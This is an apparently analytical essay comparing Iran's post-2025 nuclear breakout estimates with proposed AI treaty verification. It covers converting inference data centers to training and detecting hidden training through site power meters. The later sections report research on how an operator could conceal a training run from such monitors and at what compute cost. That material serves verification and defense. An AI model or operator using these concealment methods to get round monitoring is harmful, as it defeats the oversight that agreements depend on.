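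IAEA inspectors have also never seen Iran's fourth enrichment facility, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, or its design. Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and the agency arranged to inspect it on June 13, but the bombing began that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

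Iran was able to declare the plant so late because in 2021 it stopped applying a rule that requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build a plant. The older version of the rule requires this only about 180 days before the plant first receives nuclear material. The IAEA maintains that Iran had no right to go back to the older version.

The Institute for Science and International Security believes Iran meant to put the plant inside a tunnel complex in a mountain at Isfahan, and diplomats who spoke to Reuters also placed it there. According to the institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025), the war heavily damaged the complex. Before the war, Iran used the tunnels to store uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, and Grossi said in March 2026 that a significant amount of the 60% stock was probably still inside.

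If that is right, the best starting material and a possible enrichment plant are in the same mountain. With a working plant there, Iran could enrich the uranium without the risk of foreign satellites seeing it moved. But the plant may have been an empty hall in June 2025, and it may now be rubble. Iran has told the agency only that the site was attacked.

Satellite images don't settle whether the uranium has moved. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance but could not establish its purpose. In June, Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stock had stayed where it was, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That impression is much weaker evidence than a seal or a measurement would be.

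### The referral to the Security Council

On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Board had already found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025, for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. A year later it repeated the finding and demanded information about the declared stock.

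The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any action. After the Board's previous referral, in 2006, the Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions. Western governments say those resolutions came back into force in September 2025, but Iran considers them void.

The referral came almost 15 months after inspectors lost sight of the uranium. A formal response that slow would take longer than any breakout time governments have estimated for Iran, including the 12 months under the 2015 agreement.

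On June 17, 2026, Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would decide what to do with Iran's enriched uranium. One option was for Iran to dilute it on site under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on July 8.

By late November, the United States, France, Germany and Britain had told the Board that there had been "little if any progress", according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Iran, Russia and China answered that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones. On November 29 the head of Iran's atomic energy organization added that the IAEA must first condemn the strikes, according to JNS's *Iran*. *باید پای گروسی را از برنامه هستهای ایران کوتاه کنیم*, in the Iranian daily Kayhan, reported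 that members of parliament had registered an urgent bill for automatic withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Withdrawal would end Iran's treaty obligation to accept inspections.

### A hypothetical secret plant

Without current figures, analysts can still estimate how long a breakout would take by assuming a number of centrifuges and a stock of uranium. Iran Watch did this for hypothetical secret plants of several sizes. The largest would have 3,132 advanced centrifuges, which would fit in a space about twice the size of a hockey rink. Iran originally planned a similar number, about 3,000, for Fordow, which was secret until 2009.

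Iran Watch thinks Iran could plausibly find that many machines. Nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges were installed but not running when the attacks began. Idle machines are less vulnerable to vibration and sudden power cuts than spinning ones, so some may be usable.

As in earlier estimates, the calculation divides work by capacity. Iran Watch assumes the plant could do about 14,300 SWU a year, or 39 a day, which is nearly twice what Jones estimated for Natanz in 2013, with about a third as many machines. Iran Watch calculates the time to make 100 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for five weapons at 20 kg each. Breakout time is for one bomb, so the last column rescales the results to one significant quantity, which is 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

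| Starting material | Uranium needed for five weapons | Share of the June 2025 stock | Work | Time for five weapons | Time for one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% uranium | 167 kg | 38% | 561 SWU | 15 days | 4 days |
| 5% uranium | 2,136 kg | 35% | 5,987 SWU | 153 days | 6 weeks |
| Natural uranium | 22,425 kg | – | 19,464 SWU | 496 days | 20 weeks |

The plant is identical in all three rows, so the differences come from the starting material. By these figures, Iran had already done about 69% of the work when it made the 5% uranium and about 97% when it made the 60% uranium. The secret plant would have to do only the remaining 3%.

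The number of centrifuges matters much less. With 1,044 machines, a third as many, the time to make five weapons' worth from 60% uranium rises to 45 days. The full-size plant would need more than three times as long if it started from 5% uranium. To make five weapons' worth from natural uranium in 15 days, Iran would need more than 100,000 of these machines, nearly six times the total number of centrifuges it was running in May 2025.

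Half of Iran's 60% enriched uranium would be enough for the first row of the table, and about a tenth for one significant quantity. An attack that buried or destroyed 90% of the stock could therefore leave the time to a first bomb unchanged, although it would greatly reduce how many more Iran could build.

By November 13, 2026, the IAEA had been unable to enter the bombed plants for 518 days, longer than any time in the table. If Iran had had such a plant running when the war began, it could have completed even the slowest of the three routes without an inspector checking its uranium. The IAEA has not reported finding a plant of this kind. But a breakout estimate normally measures the time from a decision not yet made, and outsiders can no longer be sure how much of that time Iran has already used.

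### What the 15 days leave out

Iran Watch calls its results theoretical minimum times. They start when the plant is complete, the centrifuges are ready and the uranium is on site. Iran Watch also assumes that every machine performs as expected, which Iran's history gives some reason to doubt.

Building the plant could easily take longer than the enrichment. *Coming Up Short* used an installation rate of about 1,000 centrifuges a month for Iran in 2025. At that rate, filling a finished hall with 3,132 centrifuges would take about three months. The total time for five weapons would then be about three and a half months from 60% uranium, eight months from 5% and 19 months from natural uranium. With installation included, the starting stock changes the time by a factor of about five, compared with 33 for enrichment alone. Iran would probably install centrifuges more slowly than in 2025, since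 it would have to hide the work and has lost many of its centrifuge facilities.

If the uranium lies under debris in the Isfahan tunnels, Iran would also have to dig it out and perhaps transport it, while Israel, the United States and the IAEA watch the site by satellite. Iran Watch thinks Iran might find it too risky or impractical to retrieve everything. Digging is probably the step that other governments are most likely to notice, unless Iran moved enough of the uranium before the bombing.

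Natural uranium must also be converted to hexafluoride before centrifuges can enrich it, and the attacks heavily damaged Iran's declared conversion plant at Isfahan. Iran would need existing hexafluoride, a new conversion plant or a secret one, so a state starting from ore would likely take longer than 496 days.

Iran would also need to build a weapon, and the attacks probably slowed that work. They damaged facilities for turning uranium hexafluoride into metal and killed several senior scientists with experience in weapons research. But Iran Watch notes that Iran ran a coordinated weapons program until 2003 and kept an expert team afterward.

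### Longer or unknowable

In May 2025, US intelligence estimated Iran's breakout time at probably less than a week. Some analysts conclude that the June attacks lengthened it. In September 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security judged that the attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Grossi said in October 2026 that nothing indicated that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Iranian officials have said that the country is no longer enriching uranium.

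Iran Watch agrees that the attacks set the program back, but calls the time Iran would now need for a small arsenal "impossible to predict". Its scenarios run from less than a month, once a secret plant is ready, to several years if Iran can recover little or nothing. Iran had about 18,000 centrifuges running and nearly 4,000 advanced ones idle. The institute's figure of nearly 22,000 apparently counts the idle machines as lost, but Iran Watch thinks some could be salvaged.

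The two judgments conflict less than they appear to. The institute has good evidence for its conclusion, which covers the bombed plants, while Iran Watch's conclusion covers the whole country, including sites nobody has inspected. The institute itself named Pickaxe Mountain, another tunnel complex, as a place where Iran might rebuild its centrifuge program.

The attacks probably lengthened Iran's actual breakout time, because Iran now has no enrichment plant known to work and would need time to set one up. But nobody can reliably estimate the increase, and a breakout time of days remains possible if Iran has both a secret plant and a tenth of its 60% enriched uranium. The prewar estimate was very short but based on measurements, while any estimate made now depends mainly on what the analyst assumes about hidden equipment.

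A longer breakout time also helps other governments only if they notice when a breakout begins. At Fordow in 2023, inspectors found an unreported change after five days. At a secret plant, detection would depend on intelligence agencies. Iran Watch points out that Israeli intelligence had thoroughly penetrated the nuclear program by June 2025, which might deter Iran from trying. Other governments can't verify that Israel still has this access, and they would have to act on secret evidence that Iran would dispute.

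Finding the 60% uranium would reduce the uncertainty more than any other step. If inspectors located all 440.9 kg and sealed it, Iran could not use its fastest route without breaking the seals. Iran would still have its 20% uranium, which is enough for one weapon by Iran Watch's figures, but a larger arsenal would have to come from 5% or natural uranium. At the hypothetical plant, five weapons would then take about five months instead of two weeks. Diluting the 60% uranium to 5%, as the June 2026 memorandum could have allowed, would have a similar effect and be harder to reverse than a seal. Neither measure requires the IAEA to know how many centrifuges Iran has.

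## Switching a declared data center from inference to training

In a breakout estimate for a data center, chips would take the place of centrifuges, and existing AI models would take the place of enriched uranium. No international agreement limits AI training yet, so the comparison applies only to proposed ones. Under such an agreement, a state would declare its large data centers, promise to use some of them only to run finished models, and accept monitoring. Its breakout time would be how long it needed to switch one of these inference-only sites to training and finish a forbidden run.

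Guesses about how long the switch would take vary widely. In June 2025, during the strikes on Iran, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that some specific but important changes might take hours, minutes or even seconds, while the most dangerous activities might take months or more. He concluded, "We just don't know yet." For a large training run, simple division gives a first estimate, much as it does for a centrifuge plant.

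### The same chips do both jobs

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns a question into an answer. In training, computers repeatedly run the model on enormous amounts of text, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly. Inference uses the finished weights without changing them, for example when somebody asks a chatbot a question. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model improves from feedback on its own answers. It consists largely of inference, so it differs less from inference than other training does.

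In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that training and inference are hard to tell apart at the chip level because both come down to basic arithmetic. They wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in March 2026, concludes that most chips used to run AI can also train it. A site declared for inference can therefore also be used for training, just as a plant that makes reactor fuel can also be used to make weapons-grade uranium.

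The overlap between training and inference hardware used to be smaller. *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, kept separate groups of machines for the two jobs, training models mainly on V100 chips and running them on T4s, which had a fraction of the V100's resources. An inference site full of T4s would have made a poor training site. Today's large language models need powerful chips for inference too. The Chinese company DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models entirely on H800s, powerful Nvidia chips, and moved some of those machines to research and training at night, according to its own account in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*.

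The overlap between training and inference hardware may shrink again. Some manufacturers sell inference chips, and in 2026 Nvidia began offering a dedicated inference rack alongside its general-purpose chips, according to Rack2Cloud's *The Training/Inference Split Is Now Hardware*. MIRI thinks that inference chips from companies like Groq would probably be inefficient at the main stage of training, if they worked at all, but that a determined state might manage to use them. Scher and Thiergart cite a case in which somebody adapted Amazon's Inferentia, an inference chip, for training. They conclude that a specialized chip is good evidence of compliance only if its designers deliberately made it bad at training.

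### How long a training run takes

The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. This number plays the part of the SWU that an enrichment task requires, and the speed of the data center plays the part of the plant's yearly capacity:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Speed here means the peak number of operations a chip can do per second. Utilization is the share of that peak that goes into useful training. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

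As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the computation used in a training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, does about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. A site running 200,000 H100s at 40% utilization does 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and would finish a run of that size in about 72 days. Sixteen chips, the most that one proposed agreement would leave unmonitored, would need about 2,500 years.

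| Training run | 200,000 chips | 20,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 72 days | 2 years | 2,500 years |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 days | 72 days | 250 years |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | 11 hours | 5 days | 16 years |

The last row is an estimate based on figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model uses 37 billion of its weights to process each token, or fragment of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per token for each weight in use, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The site probably could not finish in 11 hours, because a run this small could not keep 200,000 chips busy, but the row illustrates how quickly a very large site could repeat work that was recently near the frontier.

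A site of this size is realistic. Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that xAI built for its Grok models, has over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*.

The 72-day estimate depends heavily on its inputs. At 20% utilization, the run would take 145 days. If the operator trained at lower numerical precision, as DeepSeek did for much of its arithmetic, an H100's peak speed would double and the time could fall to 36 days. The largest runs have probably also grown since September 2025. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, states that the computing used for training had roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. On that trend, the largest run in September 2026 would take 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the same 200,000 chips would need more than nine months.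 That is an extrapolation, not a published estimate for any model.

Breakout time depends on the size of training run that an agreement forbids, which could be far below the record. If the limit were 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the site could reach it in a week. A large data center that complies fully with such an agreement could therefore be closer to a violation than Natanz was to a bomb in 2013.

### What a switch requires

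The formula assumes that the site is ready to train. A large inference site already has much of what training requires, but probably not everything.

| Requirement | In a large inference site | What the operator might have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Software and data | usually absent | training code and files, which can be ready in advance |
| Memory | enough in total | software to spread one model over more chips |
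| Fast links | within each group of machines that runs a copy of the model | links between the groups |
| Power and cooling | enough for most of the chips at full load | extra supply, and equipment to smooth the load |
| The existing service | running | other machines to take it over, if it is to continue |

Software and data are the easiest part of the switch for an organization that trains models elsewhere. At four bytes per token, DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens come to about 60 terabytes. That fits on a few large hard drives, and a 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry it in under an hour and a half. Collecting and cleaning the text takes far longer, as does getting the code to work reliably across thousands of chips. But a state could do both before it broke any rule, so neither has to add to the time between the decision and the finished model.

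Training needs more memory than inference because the chips have to hold gradients and optimizer states as well as the weights. Gradients indicate how each weight should change, and optimizer states are running records that keep the changes steady. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they fit in nine H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A common training setup uses about 16 bytes per weight, which requires about 135 H100s, not counting the memory for intermediate results.

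A site with 200,000 chips has more than a thousand times that much memory, so the operator only has to divide the model among more chips, which standard software does. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, used such software to fine-tune a model with 70 billion weights. The software split the weights, gradients and optimizer states among the machines and moved them into the machines' ordinary memory to free memory on the chips.

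### Links between machines

An inference site is more likely to lack fast links than anything else training requires. In training, thousands of chips process different portions of the data at the same time and must combine their gradients after each step before continuing. In inference, a group of chips holding one copy of the model can answer users without communicating with other groups. Scher and Thiergart therefore consider text inference possible with very little communication between groups, while large training runs need a great deal.

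DeepSeek's model illustrates the difference. The LMSYS post *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test on 12 machines with eight H100s each. The speeds per machine were 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second. Even if every machine did both at once, a group of 128 chips would exchange less than five megabytes of text per second with the outside world, at four bytes per token. A full set of gradients for the same model, at two bytes per weight, is 1.3 terabytes, which would take about three days to send at five megabytes per second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates training runs in which the chips exchange gradients about once a second.

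Few real sites have connections that limited. In the LMSYS test, one copy of the service ran on 96 chips in 12 machines, so inference with a large model already requires fast links among a dozen machines. An operator who moves chips between inference and training, as DeepSeek does, has a reason to build a fast network throughout the site. If the operator has linked the machines only within small groups, technicians would have to install switches and cables for the whole site. This work is slow and more visible than loading new software.

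Missing network links delay a switch to training but don't rule it out. Developers are finding ways to train with less communication, and Scher and Thiergart expect progress in this area to let many data centers work as one. This weakens any assurance based on a site's wiring or small size.

A data center with enough chips and links may still be poorly suited to training if its chips differ. Colossus 1 contains H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, according to Thubron's *SpaceX will help power Claude with 220,000 Nvidia GPUs*. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI by 2026, leased the entire site in May of that year to a competitor, Anthropic, which uses it to run its Claude models. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* attributes the lease partly to this mixture, which made the site inefficient for training. Every training step has to wait for the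 slowest chip, so faster chips sit idle, whereas in inference each group of chips can work at its own pace.

Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, gives a slightly different account, based on Bloomberg's reporting, in which SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Both accounts explain why the company preferred to train elsewhere, but neither establishes that Colossus 1 could not train a large model alone. Tom's Hardware itself calls the site Grok's original cluster. A company with a newer data center has little reason to use an inefficient one, but a state racing to finish a forbidden training run might accept half the usual speed.

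### Power, cooling and the lost service

An inference site may also have too little electricity to run every chip at full load. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements from cloud data centers in which training clusters peaked within about 3% of their maximum rated power, while inference clusters peaked about 21% below it. Machines that serve users don't all draw their peak power at the same moment, so an operator can install about 30% more of them on the same supply.

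If an operator had sized the power supply for inference, it could support only about four fifths of the machines in training. The run would take about a quarter longer, or 91 days instead of 72. Running all the chips a little slower might lengthen the run less than switching some off. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so a cooling system sized for inference would impose a similar limit.

Training also makes a site's power draw less steady. The chips all compute at once and then pause to exchange data, so the site's load rises and falls about once a second. Vercellino and colleagues note that these swings can reach megawatts and disturb the electricity grid. A converted site might need batteries or software to smooth them, and an inspector with a power meter could use them to detect the switch.

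Switching the site to training would also disrupt the service it was providing. SpaceX charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, according to Constantin. At that price, 72 days of the site's capacity are worth about $3 billion. Anthropic used the added capacity to double some usage limits for Claude and remove restrictions at peak times, so losing the site would probably force it to reverse those changes. A government might consider a forbidden model worth the cost, but it would be hard to keep millions of affected users from noticing.

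The operator could keep the inference service running by training only on idle chips. In one of ByteDance's inference clusters, about 65% of the chips were busy on average during a week in October 2020. Demand peaked at night and was lowest before dawn, at less than half the peak. Li and colleagues designed software that lends idle machines to training jobs and takes them back when users return. In a simulation based on 15 days of company records, the software shortened the average wait for training jobs by about a third. They also built a prototype on 64 chips.

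A site with 200,000 chips, 35% of them idle on average, could finish the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about seven months without interrupting its service. This estimate is optimistic, because one enormous run is harder to resize than many small ones. Li and colleagues allowed only jobs that scaled well to change size, and about a fifth of ByteDance's training jobs could run on any type of chip. Anthropic's eagerness to lease Colossus 1 also suggests that operators have less idle capacity in 2026 than ByteDance had in 2020. But a state in no hurry could accept a slower run to cause less disturbance.

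### The missing conversion time

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how long it takes to switch a real inference site to a single large training run. The closest evidence comes from cases that differ from a breakout in important ways.

DeepSeek's nightly change is the most encouraging example for a state that wants to move quickly, because it switches part of a working inference system to other uses within hours. However, DeepSeek designed its system for this and released only the machines it did not need at night. DeepSeek does not give the size of the training jobs, so the machines may have run many small experiments.

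Colossus 1, a site built for training, was switched to inference on a much larger scale, which is the easier direction. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that its full capacity would be available to Anthropic within a month. That month was an expected time, not a measured one, and it included the transfer from one company to another, which a state switching its own site would not have to arrange.

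Conversion may therefore take from hours, at a site that already handles both inference and training, to months, at one that needs a new network. This delay matters more for shorter runs. A month of preparation would lengthen a 72-day run by about 40%, but it would stretch a one-week run to more than five weeks. By 2025, Iran's program had reached a similar point, where preparation could take longer than enrichment.

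Published calculations for AI are best cases, like the simple division for centrifuges. Analysts who argued about Natanz in 2011 could check their assumptions against quarterly figures for the plant's output. A comparable check for a data center would require an operator to convert a large site and publish how long the conversion took and what utilization the site reached.

### Model weights as a stock

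In the proposed parallel, the weights of an existing model correspond to a stock of LEU. They contain the result of a completed training run, so a developer can continue training from them instead of starting with random numbers. The essay *AI breakout time*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, treats the most capable permitted model as a violator's starting point.

One important similarity is that earlier work can shorten both kinds of breakout. In the earlier uranium example, the plant had done 72% of the work by the time it had made reactor fuel. If an existing model represented the same share of a forbidden run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 200,000 chips could finish the remaining 28% in about 20 days, instead of 72 days for the full run. An agreement that counted only new training would not account for this head start.

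An inference site has to keep a copy of the model's weights to answer its users, whereas a centrifuge plant can ship its LEU abroad and keep operating, as Natanz did under the 2015 agreement. The best starting material for a breakout is therefore already on site. A state could obey a rule against moving weights between sites and still have a head start at every declared inference site.

But unlike earlier enrichment, earlier training does not reliably reduce the remaining work by the same amount. If the forbidden model would be much larger than the old one, the developer may have to start largely from scratch. Further training of the old model may also bring diminishing returns, so the 20 days above are an illustration rather than a forecast.

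A more basic difference between weights and uranium is that weights can be copied with almost no effort. Iran used up LEU when it made 20% or 60% uranium, so an inspector who found a tonne missing would have evidence that something was wrong. A developer who copies a model still has the original, so nothing is missing. Deleting weights is also harder to verify than shipping uranium abroad. The IAEA could confirm that Iran had given up 98% of its enriched uranium by measuring what remained, but nobody can count a file's hidden copies.

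*AI breakout time* proposes destroying the weights of the most capable models so that any breakout would have to start from a weaker one. It acknowledges that the starting point can't be pushed back further than the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. The essay estimates that these are only six to eight months behind the leading closed models. Thousands of people may already have copies, so no agreement could recover them all. It is as if every state permanently owned a stock of partly enriched uranium that became more enriched whenever a developer released a better open model.

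A developer can also benefit from a model without having its weights. In distillation, the developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, which it can collect through an ordinary paid service. According to *AI breakout time*, this lets competitors get within one or two generations of the frontier quickly and cheaply. The essay adds that capable models help researchers develop the next ones, so progress speeds up as it approaches the dangerous level. LEU, by contrast, shortens the remaining enrichment work but does not speed up the centrifuges or help the engineers work better.

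### FLOP measure effort, not capability

The comparison with uranium is weakest at the end point. Weapons-grade uranium has a physical definition, and a laboratory can measure whether a sample meets it. FLOP measure only how much arithmetic went into a model. Two training runs of the same size can produce models of very different ability, depending on the data, the model's design and the developers' skill. A site that completes a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP may or may not have made the dangerous model that the agreement was meant to prevent.

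The opposite error is also possible, since some important changes to a model need little training. Vercellino and colleagues used a fine-tuning technique that freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of additional numbers, which takes a small fraction of the memory and arithmetic of full training. If a change of this size gave a permitted model a forbidden ability, a breakout could take hours on a small part of the site. Brundage may have had this kind of case in mind when he wrote of minutes or seconds. The formula would still give the correct training time, but a limit on the total FLOP of large runs would not catch the violation.

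Better algorithms cause a more lasting problem, because they reduce the number of FLOP needed for a given ability. Uranium enrichment has no real equivalent, because the 193 SWU needed for a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium in the earlier example is fixed as long as the tails stay at the same level. Better centrifuges increase a plant's capacity, but engineers have to manufacture and install each one. A better training algorithm is software, so every chip already in place can run it as soon as the developer has a copy.

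*AI breakout time* gives the example of somebody leaking a method that makes training 20% more efficient. The 72-day run would then take 60 days at every site that adopted the method, without any new chips. A tenfold improvement would reduce it to about a week. If the FLOP needed for a given ability halved every year, a decade of progress would cut the time needed by a group with 16 chips from 2,500 years to about two and a half. The halving rate is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that even a very large margin would not last indefinitely.

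Scher and Thiergart conclude that the thresholds in an agreement have to account for progress that makes smaller amounts of computing more capable over time. The 2015 agreement with Iran could keep the same limits on centrifuges for ten years because the work needed to enrich a bomb's worth of uranium did not change. With fixed limits on chips and FLOP, the time needed to train a dangerous model would shrink even if every state complied and no data center grew.

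## Detecting hidden training at a declared data center

A state that switched a large inference site to training would need between a week and several months to finish a forbidden run, depending on its size. Other governments can use that time only if they notice the switch early. Inspectors at Fordow discovered the January 2023 change because the connections between the cascades no longer matched the declared design. A data center operator may need to change only the software, so an inspector would find the same machines in the same places.

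The operator's records are weak evidence, because a state that breaks an agreement can also falsify them. Researchers have therefore looked for physical signs of training that an outsider can measure. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues published a method that needs only a power meter on the site's electricity supply.

### Why training has a rhythm

During training, all the chips compute at the same time and then pause to exchange gradients, a pattern called synchronous training. The site's power draw drops by about 30% in each pause, which happens about once a second.

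During inference, each group of chips serves its own users, and the software constantly adds and removes requests, so even a single group's power draw has no steady rhythm. Across a site, the fluctuations of separate groups largely cancel. The combined swing of N independent groups grows in proportion to √N, while that of N synchronized groups, as in training, grows in proportion to N. If each of 10,000 groups varied by one kilowatt, the site's power draw would swing by about 100 kilowatts in inference and 10 megawatts in training.

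The verifier (the party that checks compliance) would own the meter and seal it against tampering, so it would not have to trust the operator's chips, software or staff. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second covers a whole cycle of a one-second rhythm, so the rise and fall cancel out. In the simulations, averaging over a full second cut the detection rate from nearly 100% to 32%.

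### Following the rhythm as it drifts

Kimpson and colleagues tested the method on simulated power data, because companies treat measurements from whole sites as proprietary. One large training run used 90% of the power for AI work in half of the simulations, and inference used that share in the rest. Several small training jobs ran in the background in both cases, so the detector had to find a large run among smaller ones.

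Step times vary in a real training run because an overheating chip or a congested network can slow every step for a period of seconds to hours. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% of runs whose rhythm drifted slightly and 23% of those that drifted more.

The authors therefore borrowed a tracking method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame j, it measures how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies around one cycle per second. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

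V = (1/36) · max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_{j−1}| ]

Here k_j is the frequency that the path occupies in frame j, numbered from 1 to 23. L is the logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the typical power in the frame. The second sum penalizes jumps between frequencies. A training run scores well because its rhythm stays strong and its frequency changes slowly. Inference produces strong frequencies too, but they change at random from frame to frame, so a path that followed them would incur a heavy penalty.

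With the threshold set so that 1% of inference windows exceeded it, the tracker detected at least 96% of unconcealed training runs from a single five-minute window, and all of them when the drift was small.

A 1% false-alarm rate is still too high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. The test therefore combines the windows to judge a run as a whole. For each window, it calculates p, approximately the share of simulated honest windows that score at least as high, and converts it into a multiplier, 1/(2√p). It raises an alarm when the product of all the multipliers passes 1,000.

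A typical honest window has a p of 0.5 and a multiplier of about 0.7, so the product shrinks. A window that barely reaches the 1% threshold has a multiplier of 5, and five of these in a row bring the product to 3,125. The test should therefore take about half an hour to catch an operator who makes no effort to hide. If successive windows from an honest site are independent, the chance of wrongly accusing it stays below 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated honest days, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

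### The price of hiding

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator might try to hide a run, using 46 settings. The tracker still detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. Only one approach hid more than a quarter of the windows, and they examined two forms of it over a full day.

| | Form that hides best | Weaker form |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows missed | 73% | 55% |
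| Runs detected within an hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs detected within six hours | 75% | 100% |
| Runs detected within a day | 87% | 100% |
| Extra computing to reach the same result | 93% | 267% |
| Length of a run that would otherwise take 72 days | 139 days | 264 days |

In the experiments, concealment required 93 to 267% more computing, but a state would have no reason to choose the form that requires more computing and hides less. The relevant figure is therefore 93%, and tuning the training settings for the concealed run reduced it to 81%. These results come from a model with 30 million weights. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 20,000 times as many, and nobody has shown that concealment requires the same percentage of extra computing at that scale.

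In the simulation, the test detected 87% of hidden runs. For nearly all of the runs it missed, the evidence did not build up over time, so longer monitoring would not catch them. The missed runs were also not a random selection, so a state that knew the detector well might be able to raise its chance of escaping detection above 13%.

Concealing a training run also makes it take longer. At the same site, 93% more computing would extend a 72-day run by more than two months and a one-week run by nearly a week. A power meter can therefore lengthen breakout time as well as help detect a breakout, provided the state is worried enough about discovery to do the extra computing that concealment requires.

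### What the site meter can miss or mistake

The most important limit is that nobody has tested the method at a real site with many chips. The paper takes the training part of its model from published work on data centers and the power grid, but the inference part is new and has not been checked against real measurements. The paper also has measurements from a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, whose power varied by only about 0.4% from step to step. A single chip never has to wait for others, so it cannot show the large power swings that the method relies on.

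Some legitimate work has a rhythm similar to that of training. The simulations included five such loads, among them a repeating scientific program, inference requests arriving at regular intervals, and the chips' own power-management system. Detectors that perfectly separated ordinary training from ordinary inference still classified all five as training at least 97% of the time. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to a site whose legitimate work resembles the simulated inference. A site that processed large batches of documents overnight might set off a false alarm every night.

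The method also depends on the chips working in step. Kimpson and colleagues designed it for synchronous training and exclude runs that don't train this way, so it could miss the low-communication training methods that developers are working on. It may also miss reinforcement learning, which could have a weaker rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate reinforcement learning separately.

An agreement might also allow small training runs and forbid only large ones. The verifier would then need to know how much computing had taken place, which the rhythm doesn't show. Total electricity use seems a natural measure, because every operation consumes energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on A100s to examine how much undeclared computing could fit within a site's total energy use.

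In one experiment, a chip ran undeclared work equal to 41% of its capacity without using more energy than honest work might have needed. The calculated worst case was 116%, which can exceed 100% because a chip does more operations per second at lower numerical precision. Honest work at a single declared precision used between 1.1 and 2.2 picojoules per operation, so a verifier has to accept a wide range of energy totals.

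The worst case falls to 34% if the verifier can rerun the declared work on its own hardware and measure the energy it needs, and to 5.9% with further assumptions about the hidden work. But rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and no method of checking this is ready for use. If the 5.9% also applied to a site with 200,000 H100s, a hidden run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 16 months, but one of 5 × 10²⁵ would take only seven weeks.

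### Measurements on real chips

Researchers have tested detection on real hardware only on single chips and small groups of chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights, a step that never happens in inference.

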